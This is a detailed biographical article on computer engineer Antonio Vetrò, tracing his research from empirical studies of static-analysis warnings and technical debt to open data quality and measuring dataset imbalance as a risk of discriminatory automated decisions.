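# Antonio Vetrò: from empirical software engineering to data ethics at Politecnico di Torino

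## Posts, institutions and collaborators

Antonio Vetrò is a computer engineer who works on the quality of software and data and on discrimination by automated systems. He is an associate professor in the Department of Control and Computer Engineering (DAUIN) at Politecnico di Torino, the technical university of Turin, and a senior research fellow at the department's Nexa Center for Internet and Society. As a doctoral student he tested whether automatic warnings about source code point to real defects. Ten years later he was testing whether having far more men than women in a dataset predicts that software will treat the two unequally. The approach is similar, but it is less clear whether it suits the new subject, because people agree much less on what is unfair than on what a crash is.

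That trade is empirical software engineering, which uses experiments, observation and measurement to study how people build software. Much of the advice programmers receive about how to work rests on the experience of whoever gives it. An empirical researcher tests a piece of that advice by finding something in it to count. Vetrò's publications from his doctoral years, as listed by Politecnico di Torino, include several ways of doing this. In 2011 he and three colleagues monitored the electricity used by a research centre's computers. In 2012 he and three others reported a controlled experiment on sorting software defects by the categories of an international standard. Later he joined a large group of researchers who surveyed companies around the world about how they decide what a program must do. Findings of this kind tend to be narrow, because what holds for one company's code or one group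 of participants may not hold for the next, so researchers in the field spend much of their time checking how widely a result applies.

Most of the dates below come from his staff record at Politecnico di Torino. For the two professorships other documents are needed.

| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 (degree in 2013) | Doctoral student | Politecnico di Torino |
| April–November 2011 | Visiting researcher | Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering, Maryland |
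| September 2013–August 2015 | Postdoctoral research fellow | Technische Universität München |
| November 2015–August 2017 | Director of Research | Nexa Center |
| September 2017–January 2018 | Research programmes manager | ORS, a company |
| From early 2019 | Assistant professor | Politecnico di Torino (DAUIN) |
| By the academic year 2024/25 | Associate professor | Politecnico di Torino (DAUIN) |

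### The doctorate and the stay in Maryland

Vetrò did his doctorate in Politecnico's Software Engineering Research Group. His thesis is on automatic static analysis, in which a tool checks source code for possible faults without running the program.

Politecnico di Torino's record is inconsistent about who supervised Vetrò. It lists Antonio Lioy under "tutors", but the entry for the thesis names Maurizio Morisio as supervisor. The papers listed beside the thesis suggest it was Morisio, who co-authored eight of the nineteen, while Lioy co-authored none. Probably Morisio directed the research and Lioy held some formal role in the programme, though the university does not explain the difference.

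Those nineteen papers cover a wider range of subjects than the thesis title suggests. Several are about the energy that desktop computers consume, others are about projects that mix programming languages, and one evaluates a recommender system for telephone customers. At this stage Vetrò seems to have been more interested in measurement than in any one subject.

Vetrò was at the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland from 18 April to 17 November 2011, in the middle of his doctoral years, and his staff record lists him as a visiting researcher. The short biography on the Nexa Center's site, like similar ones, describes him as a postdoctoral fellow in Munich "and a junior scientist at the Fraunhofer Center". It gives no dates, so a reader will naturally assume both jobs followed the doctorate.

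The visit was short but influenced his work. From 2012 his papers have new co-authors, including Nico Zazworka, Carolyn Seaman and Forrest Shull, and a new subject, technical debt, which refers to shortcuts in software that save effort now but make later changes take more work. An earlier version of his staff page at Politecnico di Torino listed his ten most cited publications. Four of them are papers on technical debt from 2012 to 2014, all co-written with Zazworka and Seaman.

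### Munich, Nexa and a company

Vetrò held the Munich post for exactly two years, at the university's chair of Software and Systems Engineering. The titles of his doctoral papers do not mention requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a program must do. The subject appears later, in survey papers from 2017 and 2019 with Daniel Méndez Fernández, Stefan Wagner and others, both of which are on the same most-cited list. The timing suggests that he took it up in Munich.

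By then he had already begun a gradual move from code to data, well before he had a job that called for it. In March 2013, before he left for Germany, he and Marco Torchiano of Politecnico gave a lunch seminar at the Nexa Center on how to assess the quality of open data, which public bodies and others publish for anyone to reuse. In March 2015, while still employed in Munich, he co-organised a workshop on the same problem. When he took charge of research at Nexa that November, he already knew people there and had been working on the topic for more than two years.

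Nexa grew out of an informal group of specialists in technology, law and economics who, according to the Nexa Center, began working together in Turin in 2003. Their first initiative was Creative Commons Italia, the Italian branch of the project that writes free licences for creative works. They founded the centre in November 2006 to study the internet's effects on society using quantitative and interdisciplinary methods. Juan Carlos De Martin, a professor of computer engineering at Politecnico, is a co-founder and still one of its directors. The centre's earlier projects included a free legal advice service on open licences for creators and programmers, and Neubot, software for research on network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms. The centre also led COMMUNIA, a network of fifty partners that studied the digital public domain with European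 Commission funding. Lawyers and economists at Nexa had a say in which questions were worth studying, which is unlikely to have been the case in a software engineering group.

Nexa was busy during Vetrò's 22 months as Director of Research. Until October 2016 it coordinated a worldwide network of internet research centres that Harvard's Berkman Center had launched. In December 2016 it joined two European projects, including DECODE, which built tools that let people decide whether to keep their personal data private or share it for the public good.

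The projects that the Nexa Center lists under Vetrò's own name tend to concern openness. PASTEUR4OA encouraged European Union countries to adopt matching policies on open data and on open access, the free availability of research publications to any reader. OpenMed set out a common strategy with countries in the Middle East and North Africa on open educational resources, which are free teaching materials. Nexa does not specify his role in either project. In those years he also co-organised a workshop, held in February 2016, for research organisations in south-western Europe on aligning their open access policies, and ran the open access track of an international conference on e-democracy and open government in 2016 and 2017. He now sits on Politecnico's open access commission.

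Vetrò continued his research during this period, though projects and policy took up most of his time. With De Martin and Marco Conoscenti, later a postdoctoral researcher at Nexa, he reviewed the literature on using blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) for networks of connected devices. That review, from 2016, is first on Politecnico di Torino's list of his most-cited publications, ahead of all his work on static analysis and technical debt. A framework for measuring the quality of open government data, also from 2016, is second.

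He then spent five months at ORS, the only company job on his record. No posts are listed for about a year after January 2018. He evidently kept ties to the Nexa Center, which described him as affiliated with it when he spoke at a lunch seminar in June 2018.

### The return to Politecnico

In August 2018 Politecnico di Torino advertised a three-year research post on the socially responsible use of artificial intelligence in cities. The advertisement, *Selection procedure to cover 1 position for Research Fellow* (2018), already covers many of the themes of Vetrò's later work. The post was based at DAUIN but belonged to the Future Urban Legacy Lab, a centre that several departments share. The researcher was to find out which AI techniques could help with urban planning and management, and how to design them so that different groups of people receive equal treatment.

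The advertisement describes two dangers. A database may misrepresent the population it comes from, so that decisions favour some groups, or a predictive model may itself be biased and systematically disadvantage certain categories of people or whole areas of a town. In a descriptive phase, the researcher would measure the relevant properties of datasets and algorithms, and in a design phase he or she would propose remedies. An empirical software engineer would plan the work in this order, and whoever drafted the text was thinking in a similar way to Vetrò. The advertisement also means that, from 2019, his research on discrimination was part of the job the university paid him to do.

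Politecnico di Torino's *Commissione Giudicatrice n. 03/18/P/RA-CI* (2019) records the steps of Vetrò's appointment as assistant professor. The selection committee discussed the candidates' qualifications and publications on 8 January 2019 and judged Vetrò the best qualified. The rector approved the committee's proceedings on 23 January, DAUIN proposed the appointment on 28 January, and the board of governors agreed on 30 January. He therefore started in early 2019, though the file does not give the exact day.

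His promotion to associate professor can be dated only approximately. A three-year contract from early 2019 would have ended in early 2022, but he still signed as assistant professor in 2023, so he must have had an extension or a second contract. The earlier version of his Politecnico di Torino staff page, which lists teaching up to 2024/25, shows him as an associate professor. That version probably dates from no later than autumn 2024, because it lacks both a best-paper award from a conference held that September and a doctoral student who joined him that year. Some profiles are out of date. The Future Urban Legacy Lab's *Antonio Vetrò* (2020) still lists him as an assistant professor, although the lab edited it as recently as November 2025 and now counts him among its past fellows.

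Since his return he has also led contract research. In 2019 he worked for the Agency for Digital Italy on a procedure for public administrations to compare open source software before adopting it. In 2024 he worked on estimating the monetary value of the open source software of PagoPA, the company that runs Italy's platform for payments to public bodies. In 2025 the telecommunications company TIM paid for a study of AI agents built on large language models. A 2026 contract listed by Politecnico di Torino concerns the use of such agents in requirements engineering, the subject of the surveys.

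### Colleagues and doctoral students

Marco Torchiano has worked with Vetrò longest. The two published a paper with Morisio in 2011 on whether the warnings of one static analysis tool correspond to defects, and they were still writing together in 2026. Torchiano is a software engineer in the same department who describes his method as empirical. Like Vetrò, he has a fellowship at Nexa and a seat on the Italian standards committee for software engineering. He co-wrote the early code studies, the work on open data and the work on measuring imbalance, the unequal distribution of records among the classes of an attribute, so it is hard to credit Vetrò alone with the move from software engineering to data ethics.

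De Martin mainly studies the relation between digital technologies and democracy, especially who holds power over the technology. He and Vetrò have published together since 2016 and have co-taught a data ethics course coordinated by Alessandro Mantelero. Vetrò works mainly with Torchiano on measurement and with De Martin on social questions, though all three have written many papers together.

Doctoral students have done much of the research on discrimination. Mariachiara Mecati, who came from mathematical engineering, was a doctoral student from 2019 to 2023, supervised by Torchiano and co-supervised by Vetrò. In the acknowledgements of *A Study on Data Imbalance*, Mecati (2023) thanks them both for introducing her to data ethics. Marco Rondina began his doctorate in 2022. His thesis is about how to turn principles of responsible AI into industrial practice, from the datasets used to train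 a system to its final outputs, and he has worked with Vetrò on audits of systems already in use.

Giacomo Fantino joined in 2024 and is a doctoral student in artificial intelligence at Politecnico di Torino, whereas Rondina and Mecati enrolled in computer engineering. His 2026 papers cover both sides of his supervisor's interests. One, with Rondina and De Martin, estimates how far synthetic data, which a program generates to stand in for real records, can still reveal whose records were used to produce it. Others, with Torchiano and Federica Cappelluti, address a traditional software engineering problem, generating comments for source code automatically.

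### Standards committees

Vetrò has been a member of the software engineering committee of UNINFO, the Italian body for information technology standards, since 2016. Since 2019 he has also belonged to the joint working group of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC on the quality of software products and systems. The group works in the field of SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 series of standards for specifying and measuring the quality of software and data. These standards divide quality into named characteristics and attach measures to them, so that buyers and suppliers can discuss it in the same terms. Politecnico di Torino lists both memberships but does not credit him with any particular text.

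He was using such standards in research before he helped to maintain them. The 2012 experiment on classifying defects took its categories from ISO/IEC 9126, the quality model that SQuaRE later replaced. Mecati explains that the team's work on imbalance a decade later also started from ISO standards, on software quality and risk management. They treated imbalance in a dataset as a risk that someone should measure before the system goes into service, even though it may never cause harm.

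## Testing whether code warnings reveal real defects

A static analysis tool can produce hundreds of warnings about a program within minutes. Many are false positives, which don't point to a real fault, and a developer who has to read every warning may soon start ignoring them all. For his doctorate, Vetrò set out to find which warnings deserve attention. In an early plan, he named two obstacles to using these tools, the number of false positives and the lack of evidence that acting on warnings improves the code. He presented the plan at a doctoral symposium in 2010 and won the best paper award.

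### How the tools work

A static analysis tool searches code for patterns that the compiler allows but that often turn out to be mistakes. Vetrò mostly used FindBugs, a free tool for Java programs. According to *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (2008), it recognised more than 300 mistakes and questionable coding practices. It could find some by simply comparing the code with a known pattern, but others required more analysis, such as working out whether a variable could be empty when the program uses it.

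The following lines simplify an example from a student's program, which Vetrò, Morisio and Torchiano describe in *An Empirical Validation of FindBugs Issues Related to Defects* (2011).

```java
class Message {
    String title;
    String forum;

    Message(String title) {
        this.title = title;
        this.forum = forum;   // warning: field assigned to itself
    }
}
```

The programmer wanted to store the forum a message belongs to. But the brackets after `Message` contain only a title, so nobody can supply a forum, and the marked line copies an empty field onto itself. The program compiles and runs, but the message has no forum. FindBugs can find this error without running the program.

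FindBugs's developers acknowledge on its website that some warnings do not correspond to real bugs and that they can never fully eliminate such warnings. The tool is also not designed to find every defect of a given kind, so a program without warnings may still be faulty.

### Linking warnings to defects in student programs

To judge the warnings, a researcher needs to know where the defects are, and few projects record that well. Vetrò and his colleagues got this information from the exam for a programming course at Politecnico. Students write a Java program in the laboratory, and a server runs the teachers' tests on it. The students then correct the program at home until it passes every test, which leaves a version from before the corrections and one from after. Students lose marks for changing too much, so most of their changes probably fix defects.

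In *Assessing the Precision of FindBugs by mining Java Projects*, Vetrò, Torchiano and Morisio (2010) used 85 of these programs and sorted the warnings into broad groups. The 2011 study covered 301 programs of about 200 statements each, from seven exam sessions, and examined every type of warning separately.

Vetrò and colleagues linked a warning to a defect when the warning disappeared between the laboratory and home versions, a failed test began to pass, and the student had changed the line the warning pointed to. Requiring a changed line removes many coincidences but also some real cases. In the example above, the student solved the problem by adding `forum` inside the brackets. The warning disappeared, but the line it pointed to stayed the same, so the researchers did not link the warning to a defect.

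A warning type's precision is the share of its warnings that meet both conditions. The researchers called a type a good predictor if a statistical test supported a precision of at least 50%, and a bad one if the test supported 5% or less. Of the 359 types FindBugs had at the time, four (about 1%) were good predictors. However, only 77 types appeared in the laboratory versions, so the study provides no evidence about the rest.

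The researchers then read all 87 warnings of the four types and checked whether each problem had made a test fail.

| Type of warning | Warnings | Linked to a defect by the two conditions | Caused a failure, on manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call with an incompatible type of object | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Field assigned to itself | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Field read before it has a value | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Field never used | 55 | 26 | 0 |

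For the first three types, the automatic method was slightly too strict, since every warning was right. For unused fields it was badly wrong, linking 26 warnings to defects when none had caused a failure. The researchers kept this type anyway, arguing that a student who leaves unused fields behind has had trouble designing the program, so the warning is a sign of poor work even if the fields cause no failures. This is plausible, but their statistics do not show it, because they group unused fields with the three types that do cause failures. The median program passed 41% of its tests among the 42 programs with any of the four types, and 64% among the other 259.

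At least half of the 259 programs without any of the useful warnings failed more than a third of their tests. A developer who turned on only those four types of warning would have few to read, but would still need to test the program thoroughly.

Sixteen types were bad predictors. The researchers removed two of these, infinite loops and the use of empty references, after finding that all nine warnings of these types pointed to real errors in code that the program could never reach. Other researchers had reported that developers at Google corrected 30 of 31 infinite-loop warnings, so this type can be useful elsewhere. The remaining 14 types produced just over half of the 1,692 warnings in the laboratory versions. Several concern naming or wasted memory. Students had no reason to fix these problems because doing so would have lowered their marks, but professional developers might well fix them.

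The list of good types also changes sharply at thresholds above 50%. The researchers point out that the same four types qualify at any threshold from 21% to 50%. But two drop out just above 50%, and none are left above 51%. This is probably because three of the types are based on 15 warnings or fewer.

### What the thesis added

For his thesis, *Empirical Assessment of the Impact of Using Automatic Static Analysis*, Vetrò repeated the test on Lucene, a free search library that professional programmers maintain. He took 27 bugs that affected one release and checked which warnings disappeared by the next release as developers fixed the bugs. Only 9 of 332 warnings met his conditions, and no warning type qualified as a good predictor. The count of 9 is probably too low, because some bugs may have taken longer to fix. Seventeen types qualified as bad predictors and produced 292 of the warnings.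 Four of these types had also been bad predictors in the student programs.

He then compared his results with those from Lucene and with other researchers' findings. Seven of eight comparisons agreed on the bad types, but only five of nine agreed on the good types. In 2011 he and his colleagues had called their results on the good types very reliable. In the thesis he concluded that whether these types are good depends on the context, while some of the bad ones are unhelpful almost everywhere. Developers who reuse lists from other projects are therefore safer using them to decide which warnings to ignore than which to trust.

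Another way to use warnings is to count them and inspect the files that have the most. *Investigating Automatic Static Analysis Results to Identify Quality Problems* (Vetrò, Zazworka and colleagues, 2013) tested this on a company's web application with a different tool, Resharper. Some categories of warning were better indicators of faulty files than size or complexity. But the company had recorded only 78 fixed defects for the application, and the researchers advised others to use larger datasets.

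The clearest results in the thesis concern speed, which is easy to measure directly. For each of 20 types of warning, Vetrò wrote two short pieces of code that were identical except that one contained the problem. Eleven of the problems slowed the code down on all three of his test platforms, in some cases by a factor of six. In a company's web application, removing three such problems cut the running time roughly in half, by about 100 milliseconds.

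Vetrò ended the thesis by proposing a procedure rather than a universal list of useful warnings. A team decides which qualities matter most in its software, chooses a measure for each, and tests which warnings affect those measures in its own projects. It then turns on only those warnings and keeps measuring. The procedure follows from his evidence, but it is demanding. He had chosen the Resharper application because it had the company's best records, and even those were thin.

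### Technical debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992, when he compared a rushed release to a loan. The principal is the work needed to fix the code, and the interest is the extra work the poor code causes until it is fixed. Unlike a bank loan, technical debt may never incur interest, because untidy code that nobody needs to change again causes no extra work. A team therefore has to estimate both how likely the interest is and how large it would be.

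In *Using Automatic Static Analysis to Identify Technical Debt* (2012), Vetrò connected this idea to his thesis. If certain warnings reveal slow code and others reveal code that is hard to maintain, a team can start with the debts that affect the quality it cares about most. He left measuring the interest outside the scope of his research.

With the group he had joined at the Fraunhofer Center, he also examined whether different tools find the same debts. In *Comparing Four Approaches for Technical Debt Identification*, Zazworka, Vetrò and colleagues applied four techniques to 13 versions of Hadoop, free software that spreads data processing over many computers. One technique was FindBugs. Another looks for code smells, signs of poor design such as a class (a unit of Java code) that does too much. A third looks for modularity violations, where developers keep having to change supposedly independent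 parts together, and the fourth looks for grime, stray code that builds up around a standard design. The researchers could not measure interest directly, so they used the number of bug fixes and the frequency of changes in each class as substitutes.

The techniques mostly pointed to different classes, so a team that relied on one tool would miss much of what the others find. The study effectively compared three techniques, because the researchers found no grime in Hadoop. Classes with modularity violations tended to have more bug fixes and more changes. Classes with one code smell, in which methods call on many other classes, also tended to have more bug fixes. No category of FindBugs warning had a strong link to bug fixes or changes. The category that came closest, which covers parts of a program that run at the same time, made up only about 5% of the warnings.

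The group then compared how tools and people identify technical debt. *A Case Study on Effectively Identifying Technical Debt* (Zazworka, Spínola and colleagues, 2013) examined a 25,000-line web application for the shipping business at Kali Software, a small company in Rio de Janeiro. The application's team had two developers, a maintainer, a tester and a project manager. Rodrigo Spínola trained them in the concept of technical debt with examples from house and car repair, to avoid suggesting what to look for in the software. Each person then listed up to five of the most pressing debts. Meanwhile, the researchers ran FindBugs and a code smell detector and calculated simple measures of size and complexity.

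The five people listed 21 debts, and only one appeared on two lists. The researchers concluded that a team should combine everyone's lists rather than look for agreement. Each debt took an average of 19 minutes to identify and describe, and the staff found the principal and interest hardest to estimate.

Nine of the debts were known defects, five concerned design, and seven concerned documents, tests or the user interface. The researchers selected the 10% of files that ranked worst on each automatic indicator. These included every file that the staff had linked to a defect, but covered only two of the five design debts. The tools missed the storage of the same information in two databases, which two people had reported, and a wasteful use of memory. They found none of the seven remaining debts, most of which were in documents that the tools do not read.

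The success with defects is less impressive than it seems. The researchers presented only the three indicators that had matched the staff's answers best, and they counted a match whenever a tool and a person flagged the same file, even if for different problems. Many of the defects were requirements that the team had not fully implemented, often on purpose. A tool that analyzes only the code cannot check it against what the customer asked for, so it probably flagged those files for other reasons.

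The tools also flagged problems that none of the staff had listed. Zazworka and colleagues left it to future research to check whether these were real technical debt. Their absence from the staff's lists is weak evidence either way, since each person could list only five items. The study is therefore fairly good evidence of what the tools miss, but it doesn't show whether they find real debt that the staff overlooked.

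### Energy and the Munich years

Vetrò used the same approach to study energy consumption. In an experiment for the thesis, he and his colleagues ran code with and without each of nine doubtful patterns on a small battery-powered device and measured the power it used. Five patterns raised consumption by a statistically significant amount, but each by less than 1%. With about eight million readings for each piece of code, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The other four appeared to lower consumption, one by 0.22%, a larger change than four of the five increases. Differences of this size may come from the measurement itself, so the experiment is weak evidence that removing such patterns saves energy.

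He kept up this interest in Munich, and in May 2015 he helped run a session on energy experiments at a software engineering conference. Otherwise his research there seems to have moved from code towards the way people work. Politecnico di Torino lists "fast feedback cycles" in empirical research among his research topics. This work involves experiments with data-driven processes and tools, and probably dates from his time in Munich. His surveys on requirements engineering also fit the move towards studying how people work. Surveys rely on what people report about their own work, as the study at Kali Software did, and are harder to check than a failed test.

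### The method he kept

In most of these studies Vetrò chose something easy to count, tested it against the outcome that mattered, and reported where it failed. He later treated balance measures, which show how evenly a dataset represents different groups, as the same kind of indicator. Even in software, people do not always agree on the outcome. At Kali Software, five colleagues could hardly agree on a single item of technical debt in an application they all knew.

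## From the quality of open data to the risk of discrimination

Vetrò's work on data began with the files that public bodies release as open data. In *Come valutare la qualità degli Open Data*, Giuseppe Futia (2013), the Nexa Center's communication manager, announced the March 2013 seminar with Torchiano and listed the usual complaints about such files, including mismatched formats, missing documentation and figures at the wrong level of detail. He wrote that the first step was to agree on what data quality means. The international standard ISO/IEC 25012 already named a set of characteristics, but it left out many that matter for open data.

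### Measuring open data

While in Munich, Vetrò tried out some measurements on Italian public data. Vetrò, Torchiano and colleagues reported them in *An Exploratory Empirical Assessment of Italian Open Government Data Quality* and said they hoped to improve data the way engineers already improved software. Vetrò, Canova and colleagues then presented the full method in *Open Data Quality Measurement Framework* (2016).

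They argue for measuring data quality on economic grounds. If a city publishes a careless file, everyone who uses it has to clean it separately, whereas the city could clean it once. Some of the errors they collected are in the numbers. The American nuclear regulator's figures for spent fuel went up and down for months in 1982 and 1983, although the amount can only grow. Other errors come from how officials release the data. Staff once printed White House email records, faxed them and scanned them again, which produced duplicates and gaps.

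The best-known rating for open data, Tim Berners-Lee's five stars, would catch few of these errors because it covers only the format. Most earlier evaluations looked at whole websites. Vetrò and his co-authors instead took an existing quality model related to SQuaRE and attached numerical indicators to some of its characteristics. They calculated the indicators for individual table cells where possible, and otherwise for the whole dataset.

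To test the framework, they compared a well-regarded national dataset, which a central body checks before release, with files that Italian municipalities publish on their own. The indicators separated the two and also found some weaknesses they shared. This is mild evidence for the framework, because the researchers expected the municipal files to be worse, and some of the differences came from the type of data rather than the care taken over it. In *Qualità del dato open, ecco come aumentarla*, Vetrò and Torchiano (2016) suggested automatic checks for small municipalities that lack the resources to do better.

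Bad open data harms the people who try to use it, but they can at least see the file. When software uses personal data to decide who gets a loan, the applicant usually never sees the data.

### Labels for datasets

*Ethical and Socially-Aware Data Labels* (Beretta et al., 2019) addressed that second situation. Vetrò wrote it with De Martin, the doctoral student Elena Beretta, and Bruno Lepri of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute. It proposed a label that would warn engineers about the risk of discrimination before they use a dataset. The label would report how unevenly the data represent different groups, how strongly personal traits correlate with other information, and how good the data are by SQuaRE's measures. For the last part, the paper cited the open data framework as evidence that measurement reveals problems.

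They tried the label on records of credit card clients in Taiwan from 2005. About 60% of the clients were women, and ages clustered between 25 and 40. Failure to pay correlated with education and sex. The dataset had the best possible scores on the five SQuaRE measures of accuracy and completeness that they could apply, so a dataset could be excellent by the existing standard and still give cause for concern.

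Their warning about age is less convincing, because they did not know how the bank selected the clients or how old its customers were in general. The cluster may simply reflect who holds a credit card.

### Imbalance as a risk

Vetrò then concentrated on the first part of the label. He set out his reasoning in a law journal article, *Imbalanced data as risk factor of discriminating automated decisions* (Vetrò, 2021).

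Vetrò starts from the 15 characteristics of data quality in the SQuaRE standards. One way to measure completeness, one of these characteristics, is to divide the number of filled fields in a record by the total number of fields. The standards also describe how poor data make software worse and how that software then harms its users.

Vetrò adds imbalance to the 15 characteristics because it is also a property of the data themselves and can harm users in the same way. He gives the example of software that predicts when machine parts will break. If one supplier has sold millions of parts and another fewer than a thousand, the software will probably make better predictions for the first supplier's parts. When the data describe people instead of parts, the same difference in accuracy can become discrimination.

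The last step uses ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, which has organisations identify, analyse and evaluate a risk. Here the risk is discrimination, and measures of imbalance serve as indicators in the analysis. Vetrò left evaluation, which means deciding how much risk is too much and what to do about it, for future work.

The second step is the weakest. Empty fields are a defect, but a dataset may be imbalanced because the population it describes is, as Vetrò acknowledges. If 81% of a court's defendants are men, a dataset with equal numbers of men and women would describe the court less accurately. Balance measures quantify how far the data are from equal shares, not how well they represent a population.

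Engineers already have techniques for rebalancing data, but Vetrò calls imbalance a risk factor and not something to fix technically, because he wants to keep "the ultimate responsibility in the realm of human agency". He argues that a technical fix would hand the problem to yet another algorithm. His position is consistent with the mathematical result that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so somebody has to choose between them. The drawback is that engineers get a measure of imbalance without any guidance on when to worry.

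### Four measures of balance

Vetrò's law article uses three measures. A fourth, the Imbalance Ratio, appears in *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk*, by Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati (2021). All four range from 0, when every record is in one class, to 1, when the classes are equal in size. In the formulas below, *m* is the number of classes and *fᵢ* is the share of records in class *i*.

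The example uses data on COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant in an American court will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 81% were men and 19% women. Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati count values below 0.33 as imbalanced, values above 0.67 as balanced, and those in between as uncertain.

| Measure | Formula | Value for sex in COMPAS | Category |
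|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | m/(m − 1) × (1 − Σ fᵢ²) | 2 × (1 − 0.692) = 0.62 | Uncertain |
| Shannon | −(1/ln m) × Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ | 0.486/0.693 = 0.70 | Balanced |
| Simpson | 1/(m − 1) × (1/Σ fᵢ² − 1) | 1/0.692 − 1 = 0.44 | Uncertain |
| Imbalance Ratio | smallest fᵢ / largest fᵢ | 0.19/0.81 = 0.23 | Imbalanced |

The same 81 to 19 split therefore falls into all three categories, depending on the measure.

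The published table gives 0.05 for the last value, which must be a mistake. A ratio that low would mean that fewer than 5% of the defendants were women, but the other three values in the same row fit 19%. The error does not change the category, and correcting it would have little effect on the study's overall results.

With two classes, all four measures rise as the smaller class grows, so they rank datasets in the same order. They disagree in the table only because the same cut-offs are used for all four, although their scales differ. With more classes, the order can differ too. For example, if one of three classes is empty and the other two are equal, Gini is 0.75 and the Imbalance Ratio is 0.

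None of the measures identifies which group is at risk. This matters for COMPAS, where Vetrò attributes the bias against black defendants mainly to imbalance, since 51% of the records concern black defendants and 34% white defendants. But if a shortage of data had caused the harm, white defendants should have fared worse. He also points out that black reoffenders make up 27% of all records and white reoffenders 13%. This gives recorded reoffending rates of about 52% and 39%, a difference that the balance between ethnic groups does not capture.

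### Does imbalance predict unfair treatment?

Vetrò and colleagues first checked whether the measures match human judgement. They made up 24 distributions, agreed among themselves whether each was balanced, imbalanced or uncertain, and compared the measures with their answers. The Imbalance Ratio matched their answers 88% of the time, Simpson 67%, and Gini and Shannon 58%. Every measure got the twelve easy cases right. On the other twelve, Gini and Shannon each matched only two answers, because both tend to give high values. The researchers suggested trying lower cut-offs for these two.

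The more important test used six datasets on criminal justice, credit, income and school results. For each protected attribute, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, the researchers compared how balanced the groups were in the data with how differently software treated them. Two datasets already contained risk scores. For the other four, they trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest.

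They measured three gaps between groups. The first is in the share of people who receive a positive prediction, such as "will reoffend". The second is in the true positive rate, the share of actual positive cases that the software identifies. The third is in the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that it wrongly labels positive. Where an attribute had more than two groups, they averaged the gaps over all pairs.

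The table shows rank correlations between balance and each gap. A value of −1 would mean that the least balanced attribute always had the largest gap, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Measure | Positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance Ratio | −0.51 | −0.67 | −0.29 |
| Simpson | −0.44 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Shannon | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| Gini | −0.28 | −0.47 | 0.01 |

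The Imbalance Ratio did best, but all four measures were poor at detecting gaps in false positives. Those gaps were central to the COMPAS controversy, in which ProPublica showed that black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The measures also missed some disparities entirely. For example, COMPAS treated age groups very differently, although age was fairly well balanced by most of the measures.

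Some of the correlation may also come from chance, because noise in the rates for small groups can produce a large gap. In the German credit data, the software's true positive rates for foreign and other workers differed by 0.53, the largest such gap in the study. The smaller group made up about 4% of the 1,000 borrowers, so the test set probably contained about a dozen of its members.

The researchers acknowledged other limits. They had set the cut-offs and made the judgements in the first test themselves, they did not know which models had produced the two sets of existing scores, and they had trained only one kind of model. They recommended using the Imbalance Ratio together with Simpson because a single empty class reduces the ratio to zero.

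### Combining attributes

A dataset can have many women and many graduates but few women graduates. In *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable* (2023), Mecati, Torchiano, Vetrò and colleagues examined such combinations in the Taiwanese credit data. They created 14,450 versions of the data, varying the proportions of men and women and of four levels of education, then trained and tested a model on each.

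For the eight combinations of sex and education, lower balance went with larger gaps on every measure, but the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.29. For education alone, the Imbalance Ratio, the best measure in 2021, was almost unrelated to unfairness.

They also combined each attribute with the target variable, the outcome the software predicts, which here is whether a client fails to pay. This helped with one definition of fairness, which requires that among people with the same prediction, the same share of each group actually fails to pay, but it mostly made things worse for the gaps used in 2021. When they combined education with the outcome, Gini's correlation with the gap in positive predictions went from −0.09 to 0.24, so better balance was now associated with more unequal treatment. Mecati and her co-authors advise users to choose a definition of fairness first and then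 a balance measure that suits it.

A weakness in the design affects even the stronger results, such as a correlation of −0.40 between the balance of men and women and the gap in true positive rates. The researchers altered each dataset before dividing it into training and test records, so a group that was rare in training was also rare in testing. In the most extreme versions, one sex made up 1% of the records, which left about 90 people of that sex in the test set, roughly 20 of whom had failed to pay. With so few people, a gap of several percentage points can easily arise by chance.

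### Changing only the training data

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deliberately degrading the training data in seven datasets while leaving the test records unchanged. This separates the effect of a group being rare in training from the difficulty of measuring results for a rare group. They call the 2021 study "highly influential" for their own but reach a different conclusion about what causes the harm.

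In one experiment they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another they introduced label bias by recording false outcomes against that group. In the American census data on income, for instance, they recorded women who earned over $50,000 as earning less. The table gives the resulting gaps in true positive rates for four of their comparisons, averaged over ten runs.

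| Dataset and attribute | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Census employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

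Changing the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women did as much harm as removing every woman from the training data. In COMPAS and the employment data, neither change made much difference.

Ceccon and colleagues attribute the contrast to proxies, which are other pieces of information that reveal a person's group. They trained a second model to guess the group from the remaining data and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for sex in the income data and almost 1 for the X-rays, but only about 0.7 for COMPAS and the employment data. A model can learn the false labels as a rule about one group if the proxies are strong, but if they are weak, the false labels lower its predictions for everyone and the gap stays smaller. Beretta and her co-authors included this problem in the 2019 data label, warning that an address can reveal race even after engineers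 delete the race column, but Vetrò left it out when he later concentrated on imbalance.

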